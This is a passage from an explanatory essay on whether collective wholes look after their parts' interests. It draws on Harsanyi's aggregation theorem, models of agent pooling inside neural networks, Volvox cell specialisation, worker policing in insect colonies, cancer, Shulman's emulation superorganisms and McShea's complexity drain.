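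This reference illustrates the possible effects of separate interests with a small model of its own. A whole has two parts and must choose between two plans.

| Plan | Score of each part | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 9 |

The whole maximises its output plus λ times the parts' total score, so λ measures its concern for them. Y is worth 5 + 10λ to the whole and Z is worth 9, so the whole chooses Y only if λ exceeds 0.4. A whole with λ = 0.3 has some concern for its parts, but it values Y at only 8 and chooses Z, so the parts fare no better than they would if λ were 0.

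Both parts prefer Y, so choosing Z violates the stronger Pareto condition, but it doesn't violate Pareto indifference. The parts are indifferent between two gambles on Y and Z only if both gambles give Y the same chance, and then the whole is indifferent too. Harsanyi's theorem therefore applies, and the weighted sum is 9 + (λ − 0.4) × the parts' total. With λ = 0.3, the parts' total has a weight of −0.1. When Y and Z are the only plans, a whole with a little concern for its parts behaves exactly like one that mildly wants them to do badly.

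Now add a plan X, under which each part scores 5, as under Y, but the output is 7. The parts are indifferent between X and Y, but the whole prefers X, so Pareto indifference fails. X also separates a little concern from hostility. A whole that only wanted its parts to do badly would still choose Z, but the whole with λ = 0.3 values X at 10 and chooses it. The concern that made no difference before now saves the parts, because X gives up only 2 units of output where Y gave up 4. If X had an output of 8.9, any λ above 0.01 would be enough. How much a little concern is worth to the parts depends on how much it costs the whole to spare them. (It also depends on the units. If one measured the parts' scores in tenths of a point, the threshold of 0.4 would become 0.04.)

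Real groups may go against their members' shared preferences only slightly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows how much of Harsanyi's conclusion still holds when they do. Suppose that whenever every member likes x at least as much as y, the group may still prefer y, but by no more than ε on its own utility scale. Nascimento proves that the group's utility is then always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights.

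In the model, a whole with λ = 1 values plans X, Y and Z at 17, 15 and 9. It goes against its parts by at most 2 points, when it prefers X to Y. Some weighted sum should therefore come within 1 point of its values, and 9 + 0.7 × the parts' total does, giving 16, 16 and 9. A whole with λ = 0 values the plans at 7, 5 and 9. It goes against its parts by 4 points when it prefers Z to Y, so the theorem guarantees only a fit within 2 points. Valuing every plan at 7 achieves that fit while giving the parts no weight. The result ties a whole to its parts only if the whole overrides them by a small amount relative to the range of its values.

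### When every member gains by joining

Harsanyi's theorem describes a group that already exists. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* when agents could merge into a larger agent and all be better off. They are interested in the competing tendencies inside a neural network such as a language model, but their mathematics would apply equally well to other groups.

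One theory represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. It draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to stroking one, and so tries to stroke one. In the main version of the theory, an agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome, which matches the way engineers train language models.

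To merge, the agents pool their distributions. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its agent's weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

This is the same as averaging the agents' utilities and converting the average back into probabilities, so it resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum.

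Suppose Ann and Bob are planning an evening. Each would most likely stay at home. Ann sometimes goes to the opera and can't bear football, while Bob sometimes goes to football and can't bear the opera. The figures below follow a construction in the paper, with its one free parameter set to 0.1 and the two agents weighted equally.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
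| Home | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 89.9% |
| Opera | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| Football | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 5.05% |

Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of −0.33 if they follow their own distributions, −0.20 under the logarithmic pool and −0.56 under the linear pool. Both therefore gain from logarithmic pooling and lose from linear pooling. Under the logarithmic pool they almost never go to an event that one of them hates, whereas under the linear pool each of them goes to an event they hate about one evening in twenty.

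Lee and colleagues define an agent's gain as its expected utility under the pooled distribution P minus its expected utility under its own distribution Pᵢ. They show that

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P differs from Pᵢ and is never negative. An agent can therefore gain only if the whole's distribution is less spread out than the agent's own. Under linear pooling at least one agent must lose, because an average of different distributions is always more spread out than those distributions are on average. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to random dictatorship, the method under which a country failed to behave like an agent in the pollution simulation.

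Logarithmic pooling doesn't always make every member better off either. With only two possible outcomes, two agents who disagree can never both gain. If Ann gives staying at home 60 per cent and Bob gives it 80 per cent, the pool gives it about 71 per cent. Ann gains, because the pool gives home a higher probability than she does, and Bob loses. If one gives home more than 50 per cent and the other less, both lose. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, but for some sets of agents no choice of weights achieves this. Lee and colleagues also prove that a member can gain while a smaller agent inside it loses, as when a person fits well into a productive group but their desire for sleep does not.

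#### What the measure leaves out

In the example, Ann's utility rose although her chance of an evening at the opera fell from 10 to about 1 per cent. Her utility would rise further, to −0.11, if she never went out again. On this measure, an agent does best when the outcome it already finds most likely becomes certain, so the loss of a minor interest can count as a gain, though someone who likes an occasional opera might not consider it one.

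The measure reflects suffering only if it affects the probabilities, and it leaves out fitness altogether. It also compares membership with a life in which the agent's own predictions come true, which few people could count on alone. It doesn't cover what a part could actually get by leaving, which affects the terms on which the part joins.

Lee and colleagues also define welfare more generally, as any function of the outcomes. In one of their constructions, each member expects one outcome but wants another. With three members, each could be 98 per cent sure of the outcome it expects and assign a probability of 1 per cent to the outcome it wants, which is the one its neighbour expects. Pooling makes all three outcomes equally likely, so each member's chance of getting what it wants rises from 1 per cent to 33 per cent. Getting what one wants is closer to what people ordinarily mean by being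 better off.

On either definition, the whole has no goals besides those it gets from its members. A goal of its own could be represented as an extra distribution in the pool. Suppose Ann and Bob's household acquires a strong preference for the opera, with 98 per cent on the opera and 1 per cent on each of the other outcomes, and this preference has the same weight as Ann's and Bob's. Bob's gain then becomes a loss of 1.08, and Ann loses 0.43 even though the opera is her favourite outing. (These figures are again this reference's own.) The theorems about joint gains show that a whole can benefit all its members if it is only a combination of them, but they give no reason to expect that it will remain so.

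### Control and kindness

Richard Ngo, one of the three authors, leads a research stream at MATS, a mentoring programme. He thinks existing theories of agency poorly describe agents that merge with or threaten each other. His alternative, coalitional agency, treats every agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and each smaller agent as a coalition in turn.

Part of his motivation is a problem with weighted sums. Suppose Ann and Bob merge into a single agent that divides ten cakes, and each of them values every extra cake as much as the last. If Ann's utility has a weight of 1 and Bob's has a weight of 0.9, the merged agent gives all ten cakes to Ann. Bob gets nothing, even though he has the positive weight that the stronger Pareto condition requires. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, so a tiny bribe could decide who gets them.

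A good reply is that people usually value the tenth cake less than the first. If Ann's and Bob's utility grows with the square root of the number of cakes, the same weights give Ann about five and a half cakes and Bob about four and a half. If they do value every cake equally, each might accept a deal that gives everything to whoever is easier to supply, because an even chance of more than twice as many cakes is better than the smaller number for certain. Ngo accepts this reasoning but thinks the deal is fragile, because each has an incentive to lie about how easy they are to supply, and the loser has a strong incentive to break the agreement.

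He therefore looks for decision procedures under which each member does best by acting honestly. When one person cuts the cake and the other chooses, the chooser is safe even if the cutter cares nothing about him. Likewise, in the model with plans X, Y and Z, if either part can veto any plan that gives it less than 5, even a whole with λ = 0 has to give up Z, and it chooses X. The veto protects the parts even if no one cares about them, but only while they can enforce it.

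To combine goals, Ngo favours a vote in which each member's first choice wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. On its own, this is the random dictatorship that harmed Ann and Bob in the linear pool. But Ngo expects the voters to bargain first, and Ann and Bob would both do better by agreeing to vote for an evening at home. Ngo says the theory is still a rough sketch, and he has not shown that such bargaining usually leads to a coherent agent.

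In *Hierarchical Agency*, his dialogue with Claude, Kulveit says the formalism he is looking for must use the same type of object at every level, be expressive enough for real situations, and have objects that represent intentions. Logarithmic pooling meets the first requirement, since the members and the whole are all distributions. But it cannot represent what a whole wants from its parts, or kindness towards them.

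Kulveit's idea of kindness comes partly from thinking about single minds. He says some people run an internal dictatorship and suppress many of their own motives. He would like his own desires to be able to trust the whole. This idea is hard to turn into a formula. If kindness meant a positive weight, the whole with λ = 0.3 would count as kind when it chose Z over Y. If it meant that every member gains on the logarithmic measure, taking away Ann's evenings at the opera could also count as kind.

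A group can also satisfy almost any condition about its members' preferences by changing those preferences. A cult whose recruits all want what the cult wants never acts against their preferences, so it meets even the stronger Pareto condition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss a related doubt, that the utility numbers in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being. The philosopher John Broome calls this the standard objection to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism.

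The causal test that Jørgensen and colleagues use for group agency suggests another approach, which is to change how bad a plan is for the parts, keep their usefulness and bargaining power the same, and see whether the whole acts differently. In the model, suppose plan Z now leaves each part at −10 instead of 0, while its output stays at 9. A whole with λ = 0.3 now values Z at 3 and switches to Y, but a whole with λ = 0 still chooses Z. The test therefore distinguishes two wholes that both chose Z before the change. Usefulness has to be held fixed, since a whole may look after its parts simply because it needs them.

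### From ignorance to "just as likely"

No theorem shows that a whole must give any weight to its parts' interests, so premise 2 is true as worded. Levin's "just as likely" is a stronger claim, which he inferred from ignorance about where a new collective's goals come from.

Not knowing whether something is true doesn't make it as likely as not. Suppose someone knows only that a new whole will choose between Y and Z, and wants the probability that it will spare its parts, which requires λ to exceed 0.4. If every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability is 60 per cent. If every value between 0 and 10 is equally likely, it is 96 per cent. If instead every value of the parts' share of the total weight, λ/(1 + λ), is equally likely, it is about 71 per cent. Each assumption seems neutral, but the three probabilities conflict, so they can't all be right.

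A pessimist could make a similar argument by assuming that systems get their goals more or less at random. A system could steer towards countless things, and very few of them involve the welfare of its parts, so a random goal would almost certainly leave them out, and "just as likely" would be far too hopeful. But the assumption of randomness is itself a strong claim about where goals come from.

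Levin may have meant only that, for all anyone knows, the system might not care. This more modest claim is correct, and it is enough for premise 2. It would also fit better with the rest of the Musing Mind interview, where he insists that finding out what a system can do takes experiments. He suggests trying to train models of economies, or of the flow of energy through a city, to see whether they can learn. He believes that people are nowhere near being able to guess the answers. If people can't guess what these systems can do, they presumably can't guess whether the systems care about their parts either.

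#### How the whole came about

People usually know something about how a group formed, which is evidence about its goals. If the members formed it by agreement, and each could have refused, they probably expected to gain from it. This is the best case for something like Harsanyi's Pareto condition. But the agreement covers only those who made it and what they could foresee, and their children may become members on terms they were never asked about.

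If somebody designed the whole, its goals are likely to reflect what the designer wanted, and they will include the parts' interests if the designer shared or considered those interests. A cooperative designed by its future members will probably have goals that cover working conditions. The engineers who built the actor and the critic wanted the system to earn reward and had no reason to ask what would be good for either component.

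Selection favours groups that outlast or outgrow their rivals. A group that ruins its members may not last long, so the surviving groups will tend to keep their members in working order, but selection does not favour doing more than that. This argument does not apply to a group that has never had rivals.

A conqueror takes in new members without their consent, and its goals were formed before they joined. It will probably give their interests little weight at first, though it may still treat them tolerably if it wants their taxes.

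An invented example shows how much this evidence could matter. Suppose half of all wholes give their parts substantial weight. Of these, 60 per cent began by agreement and 10 per cent by conquest. Of the rest, 20 per cent began by agreement and 40 per cent by conquest. A whole that began by agreement then has a 75 per cent chance of giving its parts substantial weight, and one that began by conquest has a 20 per cent chance. Nobody has measured the real proportions, but someone who did would learn much more than "just as likely" conveys.

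Levin worries most about new wholes with no evolutionary history. If people build such a whole, it will still have designers, owners, contracts and perhaps votes to examine. Many wholes have mixed origins. Ten friends may found a company by agreement, a lawyer may design its rules, and competition may then drive out companies that treat their staff more generously. If a larger firm later buys the company against the founders' wishes, the original agreement is a poor guide to the company's current goals.

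## Sacrifice of parts in bodies and insect colonies

According to premise 3, a whole can sacrifice the parts it has absorbed. If this is true anywhere, it should be true of bodies and insect colonies, because their members are more completely absorbed than any employee or citizen. Bodies and colonies have no founding agreement, but biologists know a great deal about how they treat their members.

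### How cells became parts

Every cell in a human body descends from cells that lived alone. Biologists call it an evolutionary transition in individuality when units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a new individual. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the best-known account of these transitions in 1995. In their account, genes joined into simple cells, simple cells into complex cells, complex cells into many-celled organisms, and some organisms into societies such as ant colonies.

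Michod (2007), in *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*, describes each transition as a transfer of fitness from the old units to the new individual. His main example is *Volvox carteri*, a ball-shaped green alga with about 2,000 small swimming cells and up to 16 large reproductive cells. The ball is denser than water, so the swimming cells keep it near the light by beating their flagella (whip-like threads), but they never divide and so leave no descendants.

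In *Volvox*, a single gene, regA, keeps the swimming cells sterile by suppressing their growth. If a mutation disables it, these cells can reproduce again but lose the ability to swim, which harms the whole colony. Michod and a colleague traced regA to a gene that a single-celled ancestor switched on in hard times, when it was better to stay alive and reproduce later. In *Volvox*, development switches the gene on permanently in certain cells, so they never reproduce.

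*The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Michod, 2006) uses a simple model to show why a group can benefit from this. The more a cell contributes to reproduction (b), the less it contributes to survival (v). A cell that lives alone needs both, so its fitness is v × b. In a group, some cells can provide survival and others reproduction, so the group's fitness is the average v times the average b. The figures below use the trade-off from Michod's simulation, v = e^(−4b).

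| | Reproduction (b) | Survival (v) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible lone cell | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.092 |
| Reproductive specialist | 1 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Survival specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group with half of each | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.255 |

Either specialist would do very badly alone, but the mixed group is nearly three times as fit as the best lone cell. In general,

W = w̄ − Cov(v, b),

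where W is the group's fitness and w̄ is the average of its cells' separate fitnesses, here 0.009. The covariance is negative when cells that are good at one task are bad at the other. Here it is about −0.245, and this accounts for almost all of the group's fitness.

Michod simulated 10,000 cells in groups of six. After 100 generations, every cell specialized completely in either swimming or reproduction. The groups were about twice as fit as the best lone cell, even though chance left many of them with an uneven mix of the two kinds, while the average fitness of the cells had fallen almost to zero. Michod calls both kinds of specialist altruists. But a cell's fitness here means how well it would survive and reproduce without the others. In a real group, a reproductive cell can leave many descendants because the swimming cells keep it afloat, while the swimming cells leave none.

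Close kinship makes sacrifice possible, but cells sacrifice themselves only where the colony gains from it. Simulated cells never specialise when each can do both jobs reasonably well at once, so none of them gives anything up. The algae seem to fit this pattern. The cells in a colony are all clones, both in *Volvox* and in its smaller relatives, but large colonies have sterile cells and colonies of 8 to 32 cells do not. Michod's explanation is that these cells cannot divide and swim at the same time for long, and that losing swimming power harms a large colony more than a small one.

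### Which parts a body looks after

In *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, Sender and Milo (2021) estimated that an adult body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, give or take 20 billion, or about 1 per cent of its 30 trillion cells. Close to 90 per cent of the replaced cells are blood cells. The daily total weighs only about 80 grams, and they attribute about 40 per cent of that weight to the lining of the digestive tract, whose cells are larger than blood cells.

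The gut discards the cells of its lining systematically. The stem cells that produce the lining sit at the bottom of small pits, sheltered from the pressure of digestion. Their descendants move upwards as newer cells push them. At the top they undergo programmed death, taking themselves apart in an orderly way, and then drop off. The cycle takes three to five days in mice, according to *Nutrient metabolism in regulating intestinal stem cell homeostasis*, a review of research on these stem cells.

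Some of the daily deaths result from ordinary wear, and a cell living alone would also die eventually, but it would have a chance to divide first. A human red blood cell loses its nucleus before it enters the bloodstream, so it can never divide during the roughly 120 days it circulates.

#### Kinds of part and particular parts

A climber may have excellent skin without ever thinking about his skin cells. *A comparison of epigenetic mitotic-like clocks for cancer risk prediction* estimates that adults between 20 and 50 renew their skin about every 35 days. Where rock rubs the climber's palms, the skin grows back thicker. Someone who examined his hands once a month would rightly conclude that his body takes good care of the skin as a whole, even though the cells on his palms in June are not the ones that were there in April.

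A body maintains tissues such as skin and gut lining by using up individual cells. The Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021), an article about research on cell turnover, compares the body to the ship of Theseus, whose old timbers are replaced until few of the originals are left. The ratios between the different kinds of cell stay the same as individual cells are replaced.

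There are exceptions. The article describes brain cells and heart muscle cells as non-renewable, and most of a person's neurons are as old as the person. The body therefore protects neurons in ways it doesn't protect skin cells. Even a body indifferent to its cells would be expected to do this, since it has no good way to replace lost neurons.

Two hypothetical towns with 1,000 bakers each illustrate what the distinction would mean for people. In the first town, a baker works for 40 years, so 25 leave and 25 start every year. In the second, the work ruins a baker's health within a year, and the town recruits 1,000 new ones every year. A count of bakers would give the same result in both towns on any day. A medical survey of working bakers might even show better health in the second town, where all of them are new and most are young. Only someone who followed particular bakers over time would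 see the harm.

Most people would want protection for particular people. A nurse who loses her job, health or life gets little comfort from hearing that the hospital will always have nurses. People also care about kinds, and some accept great hardship so that a language, a craft or a family can continue. But they rarely see the survival of the kind as a full substitute for their own, and they usually want to decide for themselves whether to make the sacrifice.

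A whole can depend completely on a kind of part without needing any particular part for long. A body would soon die if it stopped maintaining its gut lining, but it maintains the lining by discarding each cell within days. This distinction also weakens the common reassurance that no whole can safely neglect its parts because it consists of them, since that reasoning is sound for kinds of parts but not for particular ones.

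### Kinship and enforcement in insect colonies

The workers in an ant, bee or wasp colony are whole animals, and many species could not function if they all bred. Most workers help to raise the queen's offspring and have few or none of their own. The usual explanation starts from Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Natural selection favours a costly act of help if

rB > C.

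C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much they share genes beyond the level expected by chance.

Sisters in these species can be unusually closely related. A male has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to each daughter. Two sisters with the same father therefore share all the genes they get from him and, on average, half of those they get from their mother, so their relatedness is r = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so two of her workers have the same father only about one time in ten, and the average r between workers falls to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3.

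Suppose a worker could have two offspring but gives them up to help a sister breed. With r = 0.75, selection favours this if the sister gains more than 2.7 offspring. With r = 0.3, she must gain more than 6.7. (The two offspring are an illustrative figure.)

Kinship alone therefore shouldn't produce the near-total sterility of honeybee workers. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to her brothers or nephews. A colony in which everyone laid eggs would starve, so selection should settle on some proportion of egg-layers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, find it by setting a worker's gain from laying equal to her loss from the colony's reduced output. For large colonies in which nobody interferes, the proportion is

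(1 − r)/(1 + r).

By this calculation, 14 per cent of workers would lay eggs if the queen mates once, and 54 per cent would in honeybees. In real honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 lays eggs.

Honeybee workers close the gap by eating eggs laid by other workers, which biologists call worker policing. A worker's egg is only about 1.6 per cent as likely to survive as a queen's. If the same percentage applies to the two offspring in the example, the worker gives up only 0.032 of an offspring by not laying, and her sister needs to gain only about 0.11. Over many generations, selection then favours workers who don't try to breed. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When resistance is useless*, call this acquiescence.

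#### A test across ten species

If kinship keeps workers sterile, fewer of them should lay eggs in species whose workers are more closely related. But if policing keeps them sterile, fewer should lay eggs in species where policing is more effective.

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee, the only species for which all the necessary data existed. Researchers had dissected workers to find the percentage with active ovaries. Relatedness depends on how many males the queen mates with. The effectiveness of policing is 100 per cent minus the survival rate of workers' eggs relative to queens' eggs. Researchers estimated it either by tracking both kinds of egg for about a day or from the fall in the share of workers' sons between the egg stage and adulthood. The two estimates agreed well in the four species that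 had both.

Five of the ten species show the range:

| Species | Relatedness of workers | Effectiveness of policing | Egg-laying workers, queen present | Egg-laying workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

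In colonies with a queen, more effective policing went with fewer egg-laying workers (a correlation of −0.94), while closer kinship went with more egg-laying workers (0.82), the opposite of what the kinship explanation predicts. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, closer kinship went with fewer egg-laying workers (−0.79), as Hamilton's rule suggests. Kinship therefore does restrain workers, but policing hides its effect in colonies with a queen.

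These results come from ten species, nine of them from one family of wasps. Related species may resemble each other because of shared ancestry, but the pattern held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks corrected for this. Relatedness and policing are also correlated (−0.60), so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. The colonies without a queen help with this, but losing a queen changes more than the policing, since the colony is about to die and its workers have one last chance to breed. The Norwegian wasp fits the pattern less well than the other species, because its colonies destroy most of the workers' eggs, yet about 8 per cent of workers are ready to lay whether or not there is a queen. Policing is probably the main reason so few workers breed in species like the honeybee, but it doesn't have the same effect in every species.

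#### Who does the enforcing

In some species the queen destroys workers' eggs, but honeybee workers destroy each other's. This can evolve even if the workers don't care about the colony. By the usual measure, a worker's relatedness to her brothers is 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375 if the two workers have the same father, but it averages only 0.15 in a honeybee colony, where most workers have different fathers. A honeybee worker who eats other workers' eggs therefore leaves more room for closer relatives.

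Ratnieks and Wenseleers compared 90 species. In those where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, workers' sons make up an average of 0.14 per cent of adult males. The figure is 14 per cent where workers are more closely related to other workers' sons. Kinship can't be the whole explanation, because hornet workers police each other effectively even though their queens usually mate only once. Still, the result shows that a system without a ruler can thoroughly suppress its parts' interests, as long as each part gains from suppressing the others.

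The stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* are a harsher example. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by controlling how much food they get, and only about one female in 10,000 becomes one. *Melipona* larvae all grow in identical closed cells, so workers can't control which ones become queens. Up to 20 per cent do, close to the proportion that theory predicts for larvae that are free to choose. The colony needs only one or two new queens a year. The rest can neither work nor start a colony alone, and the workers soon kill them.

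Members of a colony also evade control when they can. In another stingless bee, some larvae in worker cells develop into miniature queens, and a few of these later head colonies. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, the queen, which ends her policing. This behaviour would be hard to explain if workers always did best by serving the queen. Premise 3 is therefore true of insect colonies, at least when interest means fitness, because colonies regularly override their members' reproductive interests and sometimes kill members.

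### Cancer as defection

Body cells can escape control too. A cancer cell divides regardless of what the body needs, while the body keeps supplying it with food and oxygen. The *Volvox* cells that start breeding again and stop swimming do something similar. Michod argues that many features of bodies evolved partly to prevent such defection. Programmed cell death lets cells trigger the removal of a neighbour, and the immune system kills selfish cells. Each body also grows from a single cell, so its cells start with the same genes and have little to compete over.

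Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, give an account of cancer that relies less on genes. Cells in a tissue exchange electrical signals that help coordinate the building and repair of organs. A cell that loses its connection to this network may go back to pursuing small goals of its own, such as dividing and moving. Watson and Levin cite experiments in which restoring electrical connections suppressed tumours even though the cells still carried strong cancer mutations. A cell's goals therefore depend partly on the signals it receives.

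Cancer also shows how little a body cell can gain by defecting. Its descendants may multiply for months or years, but they die with the body they have destroyed, except in a few rare cancers that spread between animals. The controls that kill defecting cells therefore protect nearly all the other cells. These facts don't apply to dissidents or strikers, so comparing them to a cancer doesn't show that suppressing them protects everyone else. A worker who leaves a firm doesn't normally destroy it and may do very well elsewhere.

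### What a cell has to lose

Hamilton's rule leads to the main objection to using bodies as evidence, which is that the climber uses up millions of cells without harming any of them. A skin cell has nearly the same genes as the egg or sperm cells of the same body, so r is close to 1 and the rule becomes B > C. The cell has almost no chance of founding its own line, so C is close to zero. If its death helps the body reproduce even slightly, its genes do better than if it had lived. Nobody has found any welfare that the cell could lose, either.

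The objection succeeds for cells, whether interests mean fitness or welfare. Bodies routinely use up enormous numbers of cells, but that doesn't show that this is bad for the cells. Insects are better evidence of harm, because a surplus *Melipona* queen loses every chance to reproduce and is related to her sisters by 0.75 at most. It is unclear whether she also suffers, because scientists disagree about whether insects can.

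The same reasoning makes the danger look greater for humans, who lack both of the features that make a skin cell's death harmless to it. Two strangers have a relatedness (r) of about zero, so no benefit to one can make up for the other's lost offspring. Humans can also suffer, and they have plans that an early death would end.

A more hopeful reply is that natural selection has shaped skin cells, but not people, to sacrifice themselves, so people should be much harder to use in this way. There is some evidence for this. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that coercion typically makes members of insect societies less equal, whereas among humans it often promotes fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People often reject a small share, giving up money to punish someone who treats them unfairly. But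 a player in this game knows who made the offer and can refuse it, which may not be true of someone inside a very large system.

Low relatedness also protects parts from sacrifice less than it seems to. Watson and Levin point out that cells from distantly related species can cooperate well when they grow together in one body, while genetically identical tissues often compete. These mixed bodies can work because their cells respond to signals that evolved among close relatives, even when the neighbouring cells are unrelated. Similarly, people's readiness to make sacrifices for family and neighbours may extend to a regiment or a company that calls itself a family, even though the sacrifice no longer helps any relatives. If so, a whole could draw sacrifices from unrelated members as long as they respond to it as if they were related.

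### Copies that accept deletion

Parts with minds might also agree to be used up like gut cells. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a possible case. A whole brain emulation would be software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one, but if someone did, its owner could copy it as easily as any other program. Shulman expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

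The advantage comes largely from deleting copies. A worker's output varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. The operators could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The operators could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the others. A copy that runs for long may develop new loyalties, so deleting it early would keep the group's aims the same.

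Shulman gives two reasons why copies might accept this, the first of which concerns personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as overlapping memories and intentions, rather than being the same individual. A copy who agreed might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting the night before, since another copy from the same morning would carry on. In a survey Shulman cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman admits that the question was about a successor, whereas a deleted emulation leaves behind only a sibling that split off earlier.

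The second reason is that a copy might expect to die in the full sense and still accept it. Soldiers sometimes give their lives for their country, and Shulman suggests that someone with that attitude might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects.

A part with a mind could still serve a whole as a skin cell does. Shared memories and aims could align the part with the whole, as shared genes do in a body. Shulman's superorganism also maintains kinds of parts while using up individual ones. The saved state lasts, while each running copy may exist for an hour. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy has reason to care about the saved state or the running copy, and the answer determines whether deletion harms it.

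The copies' agreement would be weak evidence that the arrangement is good for them, just as recruits' approval of a cult is weak evidence that the cult is good for them. In Shulman's scenario, people choose whom to copy partly for their willingness to be deleted, and psychological techniques then strengthen that willingness. Competition pushes wages down to the cost of running the software, so emulations who refuse deletion can't pay for the hardware they run on. After enough rounds of this, nearly every emulation would agree to deletion, whatever it was like for those who went through it.

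A copy that doesn't mind being deleted can still suffer beforehand. Shulman expects that most experimental changes to the software would leave emulations mentally ill or impaired, and only a few would make them more productive. If emulations have experiences, the failed copies would experience that illness before being deleted, and the survival of a healthy copy would not undo it. The scenario is a brief sketch that assumes intense competition, and regulation might prevent it. Shulman also sees possible benefits, since copies with stable and known loyalties could monitor treaties between states that don't trust each other.

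An ordinary person lacks most of the reasons a copy might have for accepting its deletion. Someone who dies at work leaves no saved state from that morning, and a colleague who takes over the job doesn't have the dead person's memories or love the same people. A human soldier has only one life, though she may still accept losing it for the sake of her cause.

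## Loss of the ability to live apart

A soldier who no longer accepts the risk of dying can desert, and a worker whose firm treats him badly can resign, but a skin cell that left its body would soon die. According to premise 4, absorption makes parts more like the skin cell, so they may be unable to survive on their own by the time an arrangement turns bad for them.

### The complexity drain

The biologist Daniel McShea has proposed a reason why this might happen to living things in general. A cell that lives alone needs equipment to feed, defend and reproduce itself. In a body, other cells take over most of these tasks. The equipment for them is then useless to the cell but still takes material and energy to build and run, so bodies whose cells do without it have a slight advantage. McShea expects natural selection to remove this equipment over many generations, and calls the process the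 complexity drain. The human red blood cell, which has lost its nucleus and its other internal structures, is an extreme case.

McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested the idea by comparing the cells of animals and land plants with protists, which are single-celled organisms whose cells have a nucleus, as those of animals and plants do. He counted kinds of part, so forty identical structures in a cell count once. It is often unclear what should count, because many structures merge into the cell's outer membrane. McShea therefore made several counts. The narrowest includes only objects that float freely inside the cell. The broadest adds structures that differ from their surroundings in composition or shape, such as the junctions between cells, and some doubtful cases. McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, gives the averages:

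| | Number in sample | Narrowest count | Broadest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protists | 26 | 1.69 | 5.54 |
| Animal cells | 30 | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Land plant cells | 18 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Choanoflagellates (close relatives of animals) | 5 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Chlorophytes (green algae related to land plants) | 10 | 1.40 | 3.90 |

On the broadest count, animal and plant cells have half as many kinds of part as protists, or slightly fewer. That count excludes a standard set of common parts, so the difference in the total is smaller. McShea worked from published descriptions and electron microscope pictures, which leave a lot out, so he assumed that every cell had the standard set unless a description showed otherwise, and counted only the additional parts. If the standard set had ten kinds of part (an invented figure), the averages would be about 12.8 for animal cells and 15.5 for protists, a difference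 of less than a fifth.

Most protists are only distantly related to animals, so choanoflagellates are a better guide to the ancestors of animal cells. Choanoflagellates also have more kinds of parts than animal cells on the broadest count, but on the narrowest count they have none and animal cells have a few. The samples are less independent than their size suggests, because all animals descend from one transition to multicellular life and all land plants from another. A biologist describing a whole organism may also list more structures than one describing a single cell type out of two hundred.

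McShea finds hints of the same pattern in colonies. Ant species with larger colonies and more castes have smaller workers, which typically have a smaller range of behaviours. Bryozoans are tiny sea animals that live in colonies. The more the members of a bryozoan colony differ from each other, the fewer kinds of body part each has on average.

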